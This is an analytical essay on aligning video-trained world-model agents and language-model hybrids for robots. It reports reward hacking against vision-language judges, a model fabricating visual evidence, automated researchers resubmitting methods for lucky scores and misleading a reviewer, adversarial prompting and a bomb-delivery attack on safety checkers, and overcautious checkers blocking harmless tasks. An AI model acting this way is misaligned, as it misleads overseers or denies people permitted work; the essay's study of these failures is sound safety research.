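The search for learned concepts meets the conditions best overall. Meta has released V-JEPA 2 and Nvidia offers its Cosmos models for free, so a small team could film actors playing frightened and calm people and look for a concept of fear in both models. Because the two models are very different, this would also test the third condition. If the team found a usable concept in each model with the same clips, the clips would probably be worth keeping for later models. If it had to start again with each model, waiting for more mature agents would make more sense.

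Researchers could run the guardrail test on the same models, using a doll instead of a child and starting with a short list of written rules. Even a disappointing result would be useful, because companies already describe guardrails as a safety feature, and buyers have little evidence of how well guardrails work when a planner searches harder.

Work on social drives would have to start much smaller. Researchers could build a simulated world in which an agent receives a reward for its own task and for the pleasure of one other character. They could include a shortcut, such as a drug that keeps the character happy and helpless, then vary the strength of the sympathy reward to see whether any range of strengths leads the agent to help the character without drugging it. The exact numbers wouldn't carry over to a household robot. But if that range shrank as the agent planned further ahead, researchers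 would have reason to doubt that tuning sympathy could work for a much more capable agent.

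## Keeping language in charge: hybrids of language models and world models

Nobody yet knows how to write a cost function that captures decency, but language models already have some grasp of what decency requires. A language-anchored hybrid, which puts a language model in charge of a world model, could draw on the value prior its language model learned from human text. Researchers could then work on making that arrangement reliable instead of looking for another source of values.

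Developers can also bring in text by training a video model on captioned clips, but captions change what the model represents, not which futures the agent prefers. In a hybrid, a language model influences the agent's actions, and how much depends on the role developers give it.

### Three jobs for the language model

The language model can set the goals. A person tells a robot running Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 what they want, and Gemini Robotics ER 2 watches the camera feed, works out the steps and passes each one in words to an action model, which turns them into movements. ER 2 then judges from the video whether the step succeeded, and retries or moves on. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, calls ER 2 the robot's "high-level brain". She doesn't mention a world model, but a planner that uses one could replace the action model and receive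 the same instructions. In the experiment with Genie 4, Gemini likewise sent the steps of a plan in words and received video back. The language model doesn't see the alternatives considered by the system carrying out its instructions.

A language model can also evaluate predicted outcomes. In *From Foresight to Forethought* (2025), a robot policy proposes many action sequences, which the system groups into six options. A world model predicts the states that each option leads to. One linear layer converts those states into input for an 11-billion-parameter vision-language model, which describes each outcome in words and then picks an option.

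Developers can also use such scores as a training reward. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system, WorldGym, in which a vision-language model scores futures generated by a video model and a policy learns from those scores. After training, developers can remove the vision-language model, and the robot acts on whatever habits the scores produced.

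Finally, the language model can veto plans that break written rules. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "safety brain" separate from the model that runs the robot. It receives each instruction before the robot's body does, along with the camera image and a constitution, which is a list of rules in ordinary language. It blocks any instruction that it judges to violate the constitution. The Google DeepMind team tested this check but didn't build the whole system.

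### What written rules add

Gemini generated most of the rules in that study. An image model added hazards to ordinary photographs, such as a chainsaw on a table, and Gemini wrote instructions with good and bad outcomes, along with rules to prevent the bad ones. Gemini then looked for situations in which a rule would give the wrong result and amended the rule. For example, Isaac Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to injure a human being, became a rule about minimising harm, which might let a robot perform surgery.

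The team tested the constitutions on ASIMOV, a benchmark of questions about whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation. The situations come from altered photographs, hospital injury reports and invented dilemmas. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered in a normal mode and in an adversary mode, with a prompt telling it to treat good as bad and bad as good but still obey its constitution. The table shows how often it agreed with people.

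| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal mode | Adversary mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| One line, called "No Rules" | 30 | 64.8% | 37.7% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| 32 rules drawn from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% |
| 128 rules drawn from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

In normal mode the best constitution added only 4 points, and the comparison is inexact because the model without a constitution answered a vaguer question, whether the instruction was undesirable. On the injury questions alone, one short generated constitution raised agreement from 89.7% to 94.7%, while Asimov's laws lowered it to 87.6%. Those questions have only 163 human labels, so the 5-point gain is about eight answers.

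The gain in adversary mode is much larger. It can't come mainly from the change of question, because the "No Rules" constitution used the same question about violations and scored 37.7%. Written rules can therefore do much to compensate for a model's unreliable moral judgment, but the model still needs what it learned from text to interpret them.

In another test, the team assumed that an attacker had already taken over the model driving a car, and asked a separate checker about the model's commands in seven situations, such as driving into a pedestrian. With no rules and no special prompt, the checker got 5 of the 7 right. It got all 7 right with any of several constitutions, but also with a prompt that told it to reason step by step and treat the situation as real. Having a separate checker seems to matter as much as the rules do, although seven cases are too few to be sure.

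Google DeepMind has since extended the benchmark twice. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which adds the limits of particular robots and videos of developing accidents. The latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. It tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe calls to the action model, recognises impossible tasks, and asks a person when unsure. Parada gives no scores for it. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, calls ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient, because passing a test doesn't establish what a specific robot may do at a specific site.

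### The argument for hybrids

Language models already contain a lot of knowledge about harm. Jindal and colleagues gave leading models written scenes based on hospital reports, such as a three-year-old with one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth, and asked which injury was most likely. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 were right 92.3% of the time on average. An agent trained on little text would have to learn this from footage of accidents, which is scarce, and would then need a reason to act on it.

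Keeping instructions in words also lets people without technical training inspect and change them. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that a factory might add a rule to stop whenever people are around, while a hospital would need its robots to keep working near patients. The checker can show which rule it applied, so a supervisor can correct a bad decision by rewriting that rule.

Besides, developers already sell systems of this kind. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) announced that any developer could use ER 2, and reported that it makes a humanoid robot stop when a person comes near and resume work once the area is clear. Improvements to such a system could reach real robots soon, whereas there is no product that work on values for text-light agents could improve.

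### Reading states that nobody put into words

A hybrid's language model can judge only the information it receives. *From Foresight to Forethought* trains a vision-language model to describe, from the converted states, what the robot's behaviour would lead to. If the training descriptions never mention bystanders, the model is unlikely to learn to mention them, even if the world model represents them accurately.

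*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) instead turns the predicted states back into images and has Gemini describe them. Gemini can also answer that none of the options is acceptable. According to the paper, outcomes over very short periods often look the same to Gemini, so the system has the policy continue from the last predicted image to produce a longer and more distinctive future. But a world model's errors grow as it predicts further ahead, so a longer future is easier to assess but less likely to happen.

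Models have trouble even with finished video. Jindal and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 was 27% less accurate at recognising risks on video than on text, and GPT-5 was 40% less accurate, though the drop was smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those models date from 2025, and newer ones are probably better. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 finds the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy. But it places a frame in the correct one of five stages of a task only 57.4% of the time, which is far too low for dependable supervision.

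Sermanet and colleagues give an example of a veto that works because the checker can see. In a video call, a user told the researchers' checker to use the tool on the left on whatever was on the board. When the tool was a knife and the board held a banana, the checker gave a violation score of 0%. When the board held a hand, the score was 92%, and the checker suggested removing the hand. Sermanet and colleagues also discuss an attack in which someone tells a robot to deliver the cake it is carrying on its back, but the cake is actually a bomb. They write that no constitution can help in that case unless the checker has some trustworthy signal about what the package is.

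A planner could produce the same problem without an attacker. Take the household robot whose planner ranked shutting a child out of the room first and walking second. Suppose a vision-language model checks the plans in that order, and its constitution includes one of the rules that Gemini generated, "I should avoid actions that could cause harm, distress, or confusion to humans." The model receives the description "push the child into the hall, shut the door, hurry to the sink with the mug" and blocks the plan. The planner then submits the next one, and the robot walks. This veto is much better than the hand-written guardrail because no designer had to foresee that a robot might shut children out.

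Now suppose the component that writes the descriptions was trained on examples about the route and the objects the robot handles. It describes the same plan as "clear the route, close the hall door, carry the mug to the sink". That description breaks no rule, so the robot shuts the child out. Giving the checker the last predicted image as well wouldn't help, because that image shows a mug in a sink and a closed door. The whole predicted video would show the push if the world model predicts it, but the checker would still have to notice it.

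### What happens when a robot trains against a judge

When a judge supplies the reward, training reinforces behaviour that scores well, including behaviour the judge has misunderstood. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this by training a robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a model that scores camera images against a written instruction; from RoboReward-8B, a fine-tuned vision-language model; or from the simulator's record of whether the task was complete, which served as a perfect reward. The table shows how often the robot opened the middle drawer and how often it opened the upper drawer instead.

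| Reward used in training | Right drawer, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Right drawer, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | – | – |
| Simulator's record of success | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer on altered images | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

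A developer who tracked only the success rate would have been pleased with Robometer. The judge also looked accurate before training. It scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, because most failures were weak attempts that achieved nothing. But it scored a success above a wrong-drawer attempt only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

The mathematics explains why both outcomes grew together. If training maximises a score r while a penalty keeps the robot close to its initial policy π₀, the best policy is

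π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β)

where τ is one attempt at the task and β sets the strength of the penalty. An outcome becomes more common if it scores better than the attempts it can replace, whether or not it is the outcome anybody wanted. Suppose right-drawer and wrong-drawer attempts both score 0.6, all others score 0.2, and β is 0.4. Starting from the rates in the table, success rises from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer openings rise from 14% to 25%. The scores are invented, but the result is close to what Luo and colleagues measured.

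Developers can apply the rule before training because it requires only the initial robot's attempts. The team used it to predict which of three layouts Robometer would get wrong in a second task, where the robot had to stack a red cube on a block with a decoy cube nearby. In the layout they picked, training raised the rate of stacking the decoy from 20% to 69%. The rate did not rise in the other two.

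They also found a fix, shown in the table's last row. They scored each attempt on images re-rendered with every object the instruction didn't name back in its starting position, so the robot got no credit for moving the wrong object. This is clever but unsuitable for protecting people. An instruction to carry a mug to the sink doesn't name a child in the room, so if the robot hurt the child, the altered images would show the child unharmed, and a reward based only on those images wouldn't penalize the harm.

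Gumbsch and colleagues report a more complete failure. They trained a simulated robot to fit a nut onto a peg, using a vision-language model to judge success. The reward kept rising, but the robot never did the task, because the model often marked the task as complete while the robot was still picking up the nut. They fixed much of this by having a second model rewrite the first model's instruction and test each version on 3 to 10 demonstrations, weighting false successes 100 times as heavily as missed ones. But expert demonstrations show the task going well, so they include no examples of a robot finishing the job and hurting someone on the way.

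Other developers have met milder versions of this problem. *VLAW* (2026), which improves a robot policy and a world model together, found its judge too generous when it answered yes or no, so it counted an attempt as successful only if the judge gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. In *RoboReward* (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, Google DeepMind's model for robots, gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that ended with a toy monkey held above the towel it was meant to lie on, but 2 out of 5 to one that opened a drawer as asked. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) studies how paraphrasing the task can change the score for the same video.

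These cases involve robots that learn from the score, but a planner's search could exploit the same gaps at run time. Picking from six options, as in *From Foresight to Forethought*, gives the planner far fewer chances to exploit the judge's errors than picking from thousands. For now, keeping the list short is probably the best protection, though it also limits how good the plans can be.

### Whether the prior reaches the action

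A language model that sets goals for a hybrid agent could have excellent judgment but little influence, because it controls the agent only through the instructions it passes down. "Put the watering can into the green bin" doesn't specify how fast the arm should move or what to do if somebody's hand is in the bin. Those choices are left to the action model or, in a planner, to the rest of the cost function. Unless the language model specifies those requirements too, the hybrid has the same gap as an agent trained on little text wherever the instruction leaves something out.

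*From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other embodied systems, notes that one action can immediately change the risks in a scene, so static text questions are a limited guide to safety. Results from Jindal and colleagues support this. The top models scored 92.3% at naming the risk in a scene, but 74% at judging whether an action would make an injury more or less likely and 66% at judging how severe the injury would be afterwards. Models also applied a robot's limits badly. Given a constraint such as a maximum weight and asked to point to objects the robot could safely handle, they pointed to a forbidden object between 38.6% and 75% of the time. Similarly, the planners that Zhao and colleagues tested usually broke norms that a language model could easily have explained, and did much better once somebody described the relevant facts.

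Training can also make a model's explanations stop matching its behaviour. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that learned to answer a question about a chart correctly while making up the visual evidence for its answer. If a hybrid's language model learned to justify plans in this way, supervisors would learn little about a plan from reading the model's reasons for approving it.

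A veto gives the language model the most direct authority, since it can stop the robot, but a veto can only remove options. If the planner never proposes taking the pill away from the three-year-old, no veto will make the robot do it. A checker can also be too cautious. Sermanet and colleagues' checker refused to let someone cut a banana because it classed the banana as fragile. *AgentBoundary* (2026), which tests language-model agents that use software tools, found that GPT-5.5 behaved safely in 99.5% of tasks that looked routine but weren't authorised, and completed only 28.7% of tasks that looked risky but were allowed.

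### Whether competition will push language out

Such caution would often interrupt harmless work in a product. If a checker wrongly blocked 5% of harmless steps, independently of one another, it would interrupt 64% of harmless 20-step tasks. Customers would complain, and the developer could respond by improving the checker, loosening it or removing it.

The need for speed creates similar pressure. Sermanet and colleagues warn that their best constitution, at nearly 300,000 characters, would slow a robot down, though the 12,545-character version did almost as well. Jindal and colleagues found that smaller, faster models, which could run on board a robot, were generally worse at judging danger. GPT-5 mini scored 20% lower than GPT-5 at identifying risks. Hansen and Xu advertise that ER 2 works out the next step while the robot is still moving. A veto worked out during movement could arrive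 after the harmful movement had begun.

For training, Wu and colleagues replaced their slow judge with a small copy that scores about 50 videos a second and returns six numbers with no sentences. The values those numbers reflect still come partly from text, but the copy cannot give reasons for its scores.

Developers haven't dropped language so far. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) describes an action model that runs on the robot itself but is still built on Gemma, a family of language models. Today's planners are also so slow that checking their actions would add little delay. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose an action, so a one-second check that could veto it would add about 6%. Safety training may even save time. After Jindal and colleagues trained a robot-reasoning model on 200 extra examples, the model broke physical constraints less often than any leading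 model they tested, and its reasoning was half as long.

I expect people to keep giving robots orders in language, since they want to talk to their robots. Language's role in oversight is more vulnerable, because customers notice a veto mainly when it stops something they asked for. A company might keep spoken commands but remove the veto, so that the language model only picks the target state. If the agent had learned mostly from video, it would then be text-light, even though it could still hold a conversation. Over several product updates, a successful hybrid could therefore turn into the kind of agent it was meant to replace.

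The pressure would grow if planners became much better than language models at physical tasks. The language model would then often receive plans it couldn't understand, and blocking them all would give up the planner's advantage. Regulators, insurers or buyers could make the veto worth keeping, but they would need evidence that it works. A checker that disagrees with people on about one instruction in eight, like the best one in the ASIMOV tests, wouldn't meet existing standards for safety functions in industrial machines.

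### Research that would strengthen hybrids

Researchers could start by testing the descriptions that reach the language model. They could take pairs of predicted plans that differ only in what happens to a bystander, and count how often the description mentions the difference. Then they could widen the planner's search and see whether it starts to favour harmful plans whose descriptions leave out the harm. This work would help almost as much with agents trained on little text, because people overseeing a planner whose states are lists of numbers also need a trustworthy way to describe those states in words.

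Luo and colleagues' check would carry over even more easily, since it needs only a reward model and some of the agent's attempts from before it trains on that reward, labelled by outcome. Researchers do have to choose in advance which harmful outcome to look for. They could stage attempts in which a robot finishes its task but frightens a doll's owner or knocks the doll over, and see whether the reward model scores those attempts above ordinary failures. If it does, training is likely to make them more common, whether the reward came from a language model, human ratings or a hand-written cost function.

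Better test videos would also help both programmes. ASIMOV-2.0 has 287 generated videos, of which 94 show a realistic injury, and five people rated each one. These are enough to compare models but far too few to train a safety filter for a text-light agent. A larger set should include scenes that look dangerous but aren't, so that researchers can measure wrongly blocked plans as well as missed harms.

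Work on the rules themselves would transfer much less, and most of the money spent on it would be lost if developers later removed the component that reads the rules. Better constitutions, prompts that resist manipulation, and faster language-model checkers all need a component that can read. A planner trained on little text could benefit only indirectly, for example if people used a constitution to guide how they labelled images of states to avoid.

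## Starting now, waiting, or relying on language-model work

The fourth premise is that work on values for text-light agents is a better use of people and money than the alternatives. A researcher with a year to spend could look for a non-linguistic value prior, make hybrids more reliable, or work on aligning language models. A funder could also hold the money until it is clearer what the agents will look like. How well each choice turns out depends on which kind of agent comes to matter most.

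| Use of a researcher's year | If language-model agents stay ahead | If hybrids lead | If text-light agents lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values for text-light agents | Little, apart from safer robots | Some, through safety filters and test scenes | A lot, if the work suits the agents that arrive |
| Hybrids | Some, mainly for robots | A lot | Some, through tests of descriptions and reward models |
| Language models | A lot | A lot | Some, through reusable tools and help from aligned language models |
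| Waiting | The money is still there | The money is still there | Better-aimed work, if there is enough warning |

Language-model work is useful in every column, so it is the natural default. How far researchers should move away from it depends partly on how useful it would be if agents trained on little text became the leading AI systems.

### Research that carries over directly

Some alignment researchers argue that work on language models would reduce the danger even if the first AI able to take over weren't a language model. One reason they give is that researchers could apply the same tests, tools and experiments directly to the new system.

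Many behavioural tests are conversations, so they can't be reused on agents that don't converse, even though they examine only what a system does. Petri, an open-source auditing tool, puts a model through several turns of an adversarial scenario to draw out bad behaviour. A planner that accepts a picture of its goal and returns motor commands can't take part. Someone could attach a language model to answer for it, but the test would then measure the attached model.

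The idea behind a good language-model test carries over to world-model agents better than the test itself. Anthropic found that its pre-release audits had missed severe misalignment that later came to light in cybersecurity incidents. It has since added a hacking exercise that the model can't solve without going outside the permitted targets. Researchers could design a physical equivalent for a planner, such as a household task that it can't finish without hurting someone, and check whether it gives up. They would have to build the scene, though, and Anthropic's experience shows that even well-resourced testers can miss the worst behaviour of systems they know well.

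Interpretability has better prospects because one common method doesn't require the network to use words. It splits the network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and researchers work out what each feature represents from the inputs that activate it. A researcher studying V-JEPA 2 could watch the clips that activate a feature and check whether they share something, such as people backing away.

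Researchers are also building translators that turn a language model's internal activity into English. A translator for planners would work only if planners and language models represented the world in similar ways. Balestriero and LeCun connected vision models to a language model with a single linear map, which is encouraging. But their system described pictures, and a supervisor also needs to know why the planner preferred one plan to another. LeCun's design makes part of that answer unusually easy to get, because the planner's software can record the score of every plan it rejected.

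Researchers also study "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a flaw. They have given language models hidden objectives and challenged other teams to find them, and they have trained models in environments that reward cheating to see what else goes wrong. Researchers could run both experiments on a game-playing agent, but the results might be very different. A language model that learns to cheat may get worse in other ways partly because human writing associates cheating with other bad conduct. An agent trained on little text would lack that association, so a habit it learned, good or bad, might not spread to the rest of its behavior.

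Some language-model methods would hardly transfer to these agents. Researchers can't monitor an agent's written reasoning if it doesn't reason in words, and they can't train it to admit its mistakes when asked if it can't answer questions.

The general argument for transfer is also weaker for text-light agents than it first appears, because of how its supporters define their terms. They may count as a language model any system that developers pretrain on large amounts of data about the world, "including but not limited to language", and then train further. V-JEPA 2-AC, which Meta pretrained on video and then trained on robot recordings, nearly fits that definition. The alternatives they consider include language models with a memory that keeps learning, systems that combine a network with symbolic reasoning, and large groups of cooperating agents. Most of these could still read and answer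 questions, so optimism about them doesn't necessarily extend to a planner that can't.

Supporters also assume that the new AI would be at least as powerful as today's language models without being wildly superhuman, and that people could train it to do specific things. Byrnes rejects the assumption about power because he expects a new kind of AI to pass through that range very quickly. The assumption about training is reasonable for text-light agents, since developers can already train a robot to move a mug. But it doesn't cover the things developers didn't think to specify, which is where the missing prior matters.

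### Help from aligned language models

Alignment research on language models could also help indirectly, because language models will probably help to build whatever comes next, as Gemini did when it set tasks for SIMA 2 and graded the results. A language model with bad motives could sabotage its successor's training or pass on its own goals, and even one without such motives could do damage by declaring a hard problem solved when it wasn't. Research that makes language models honest and careful would therefore help with any successor they worked on. People could also use trusted language models as monitors, although monitoring a planner trained on little text would require an accurate description of its plan.

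In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes calls AI-assisted alignment research a chicken-and-egg problem. An unaligned AI has no interest in solving alignment and at best wants to impress people, who have often been impressed by alignment ideas that were wrong. He adds that by the time an AI of the new kind could help with alignment, it could very easily invent superintelligence, which he thinks would be a much easier task.

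These objections apply mainly to help from the new AI itself. Byrnes supports using help from language models but expects them to remain productivity tools. If he has underestimated them, indirect transfer could be worth more than direct transfer, because a thousand competent assistants could rebuild the tests and repeat the experiments for a new architecture in weeks.

Indirect transfer also has a downside, because language models that do what people ask are better at helping people build more powerful AI. Anyone who works on language models already accepts that downside, so it gives them little reason to switch to text-light agents.

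### The case for starting early

Some research has to happen in sequence. A team working on social drives might first find out which rewards lead a simulated character to help another, then check whether those rewards still work in a learned world model, and then try them in a robot. If each stage took 18 months, the project would take four and a half years, and doubling the staff might not shorten it much. Byrnes expects at most two years' warning, so he concludes that the serious preparation has to happen while the new kind of AI is good only for toy demonstrations, or even earlier.

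Few people are doing this work. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety that year, up from about 300 in 2022. Its list of organisations includes one person, Byrnes, working on the safety of brain-like AI. It also includes three university groups, with 29 people in total, working on the safety of reinforcement learning, which is relevant to any agent that acts on a reward. The list has no category for agents trained mainly on video.

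These figures are rough because the analysis relies on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and then on an intuitive guess. One reader noticed that the estimates for past years keep rising and suggested that the current total may be 50–100% too low, which would put it between 900 and 1,200. The data accompanying *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) give one to five as the number of people working on brain-like AI, but the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry. Both sources support Byrnes's view that nearly everyone in the field is on the language-model path, though his figure of 95% is only a guess.

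Safety staff are scarce at the AI companies too. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. A shortage of people working on language models is a reason not to move many of them off that work. But the field is growing by about 21% a year, or roughly 126 people in the year after the count, so five people would be about two weeks' growth.

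The problem is also less neglected than it appears from a list of alignment organisations. Nakamura and colleagues, who built their safety filter, are robotics researchers, and many engineers work on stopping robots from hitting people. They mostly study harms that somebody has already identified, so research on giving agents a general leaning towards decent behaviour remains neglected.

Early findings could also change how developers build the agents. If researchers showed in 2027 that JEPA encoders lose signs of distress, developers could add a training objective that preserves those signs. Once a company has built a critic, a policy and a product on top of its encoder, the same change would mean retraining most of the system. AMI Labs is still doing fundamental research, so its designers are probably easier to persuade now than they will be later.

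Early alignment work has carried over to a new architecture before. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used people's comparisons of short video clips to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. Developers later used the same approach to make language models helpful. This is only one success, and projects from that period that led nowhere are easy to forget, but it shows that a method for teaching preferences can outlast the systems on which people first tried it.

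### The case for waiting

The strongest reason to wait is that early work may suit the wrong design. An engineer developing a surgical robot first has to learn which instruments it must hold and how far it must reach, because a robot built to the wrong requirements will fail however well it is engineered. Similarly, researchers who want to give values to agents trained on little text don't yet know what the agents' states will represent, how far ahead they will plan, or whether they will keep learning after release.

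People who predict the next architecture have a poor record. *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments* warned that safety researchers had largely ignored a parallel line of work on models that keep learning as they run. It predicted that this work would produce a small model matching GPT-4 within six months. One of its main examples was the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which had done surprisingly well on visual puzzles with only 27 million parameters. An analysis then found that replacing it with an ordinary transformer, the standard network behind language models, gave about the same performance, and the post's author became less confident in the prediction. Anyone who had spent those months building safety tools for that model would probably have wasted most of the effort.

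How much to worry that early work will become obsolete depends on what kind of problem alignment is. In computer chess or medicine, researchers make many small improvements that others can combine, and much of the work remains useful for a long time. If alignment is like that, later work could build on early results about text-light agents. Some researchers think instead that alignment has a hard central problem that nobody has solved, and that progress on smaller questions won't carry over to the eventual solution. On their view, tools for today's planners are not worth much effort, but neither are most tools for today's language models.

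Work on values could also speed up development of the agents it is meant to make safe. A robot with a good cost function is easier to sell, and a world model that predicts people's reactions makes an agent better at manipulating them. Byrnes thinks the most dangerous kind of research is the search for something more powerful than language models. He thinks nearly everyone doing it already describes it in terms that sound like safety, such as "controllability" or "robustness", and that they are sincere but mistaken. A funder who paid for "controllable world models" might therefore get a better planner with little gain in safety. Test scenes, rated clips and published failures carry less of this risk because they show where a system goes wrong without making it more capable, though developers can train on tests too.

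### What automated researchers can do

Waiting would also be attractive if AI could do the same research later for much less money. The best evidence so far is in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Its automated researchers, built from Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten problems in small open-weight language models, including deception, power-seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong).

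Four agents surveyed the literature, then five more worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of these five chose a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and submitted its code to a monitor. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could see one another's findings and scores.

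On each test, the score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five tests. For example, closing 90% of the gap on one test and 40% on another gives √(0.9 × 0.4) = 60%, compared with an ordinary average of 65%. A method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall, however well it did on the rest.

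For all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the problems, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy attempts. But the agents also cost much less, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a person. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, and one eight-hour human idea would cost $1,200, excluding the cost of the processors that train the models.

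Human direction didn't help much either. The 30 runs given a researcher's idea as a starting point performed about as well as the 30 left to choose their own direction.

Another test is more relevant to indirect transfer. The team had Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, design training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, and with about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Anthropic had already reported that automated researchers outperformed people at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

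All of this work was on language models, and the agents needed good tests to aim at. Nobody has an accepted test of whether a video-trained planner treats people decently. Testing a planner is also slow. At V-JEPA 2-AC's 16 seconds per action, 100 trials of 20 actions each would take nearly nine hours, and testing 150 methods this way would take about 56 days on one machine. Faster planners and more machines would shorten this, but Chen and colleagues expect slow testing even with language models, because some failures may appear only during work that lasts for days. They worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, which gets quicker feedback.

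They also didn't check whether the improvements survive heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training that Byrnes expects to erode good behaviour. An agent that learned in simulation, with little text, would go through a lot of this training.

The team confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of them the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, and in 8 it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported result, but they were easier to catch because the agents tended to reveal their intentions in their written reasoning, which future agents may not do. Anthropic has separately found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents, which is a reason to be cautious about giving them a whole research programme.

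The study still strengthens the case for leaving some work until later. If automated researchers can search through methods cheaply, a person who spends 2027 tuning a reward model for today's planners is probably wasting time. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine the best ones. Nobody has chosen or built the tests for text-light agents, so people should do that first.

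Early research papers would help too. When the team removed the literature survey from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. One run is only suggestive, but almost all the agents' methods for that problem built on a single published technique. Automated researchers would have much less to build on if they started work now on agents trained on little text.

### A break-even calculation

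A funder can combine these considerations by estimating the value of one more person-year on text-light agents:

V = P × A × T × E

P is the probability that the agents that matter most for risk will be trained on little text. A is the loss avoided if they are trained that way and the work suits them. T is the chance that the work transfers from today's models to those agents. E, the gain from being early, is the share of the benefit that people or automated researchers couldn't recover by doing the work later.

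The unit of value is what one more person-year on language models achieves if language-model agents turn out to be the ones that matter. To estimate A, suppose that the two problems are equally serious and equally hard, and that each extra person adds less as a field gets more crowded, in inverse proportion to the number already there. With 700 people in total, roughly the 2025 count plus a year's growth, and n of them on text-light agents,

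A = (700 − n) / n

For a team of five, A is 139. For illustration, set T at 30% and E at 50%.

A year on language models keeps some of its value if text-light agents arrive. Suppose direct and indirect transfer preserve 40% of it. The expected value of that year is then

(1 − P) + 0.4P = 1 − 0.6P

The two are equal when

P = 1 / (A × T × E + 0.6)

At the 6% middle estimate for P, the fifth member of a team would contribute 0.06 × 139 × 0.3 × 0.5 ≈ 1.25, compared with 0.96 for a year on language models. The twentieth member would contribute about 0.31. The next table shows the lowest probability that would justify each team size. T is 10% and E is 25% in the cautious column, and they are 50% and 80% in the hopeful column.

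| People on text-light agents | A | Cautious | Middle | Hopeful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 139 | 25% | 5% | 2% |
| 20 | 34 | 69% | 18% | 7% |
| 50 | 13 | Never | 39% | 17% |
| 100 | 6 | Never | 67% | 33% |
| 175, a quarter of the field | 3 | Never | 95% | 56% |

A small team is therefore justified at a probability of about 5%, and moving 100 people at about 67%. Under the middle assumptions, a 6% chance supports six or seven people, and Byrnes's 72% supports about 110. Byrnes would probably reject those assumptions, because he expects little warning and thinks language-model work transfers poorly. With the hopeful values and no transfer from language-model work, 72% would justify moving about half the field.

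Another estimate gives a similar probability. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted *a* years will probably last about as long again. The chance that it ends within the next *t* years is t/(a + t). Language models built on transformers are about nine years old, so the chance of an equally large advance within three years is 3/12, or 25%. If a replacement has a 30% chance of being trained on little text, the combined probability is 7.5%. This estimate is generous, because a major advance could easily keep text pretraining, as the move to reasoning models did. The rule also uses no information about AI except the age of the current method.

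How well language-model work transfers has little effect on the threshold for the small team. If the work kept 80% of its value instead of 40%, the threshold for five people would still be about 5%, because most of the work's value comes from cases where text-light agents never arrive. For 100 people, the threshold would rise from 67% to 91%. Transfer therefore matters mainly to people who want to move a large part of the field.

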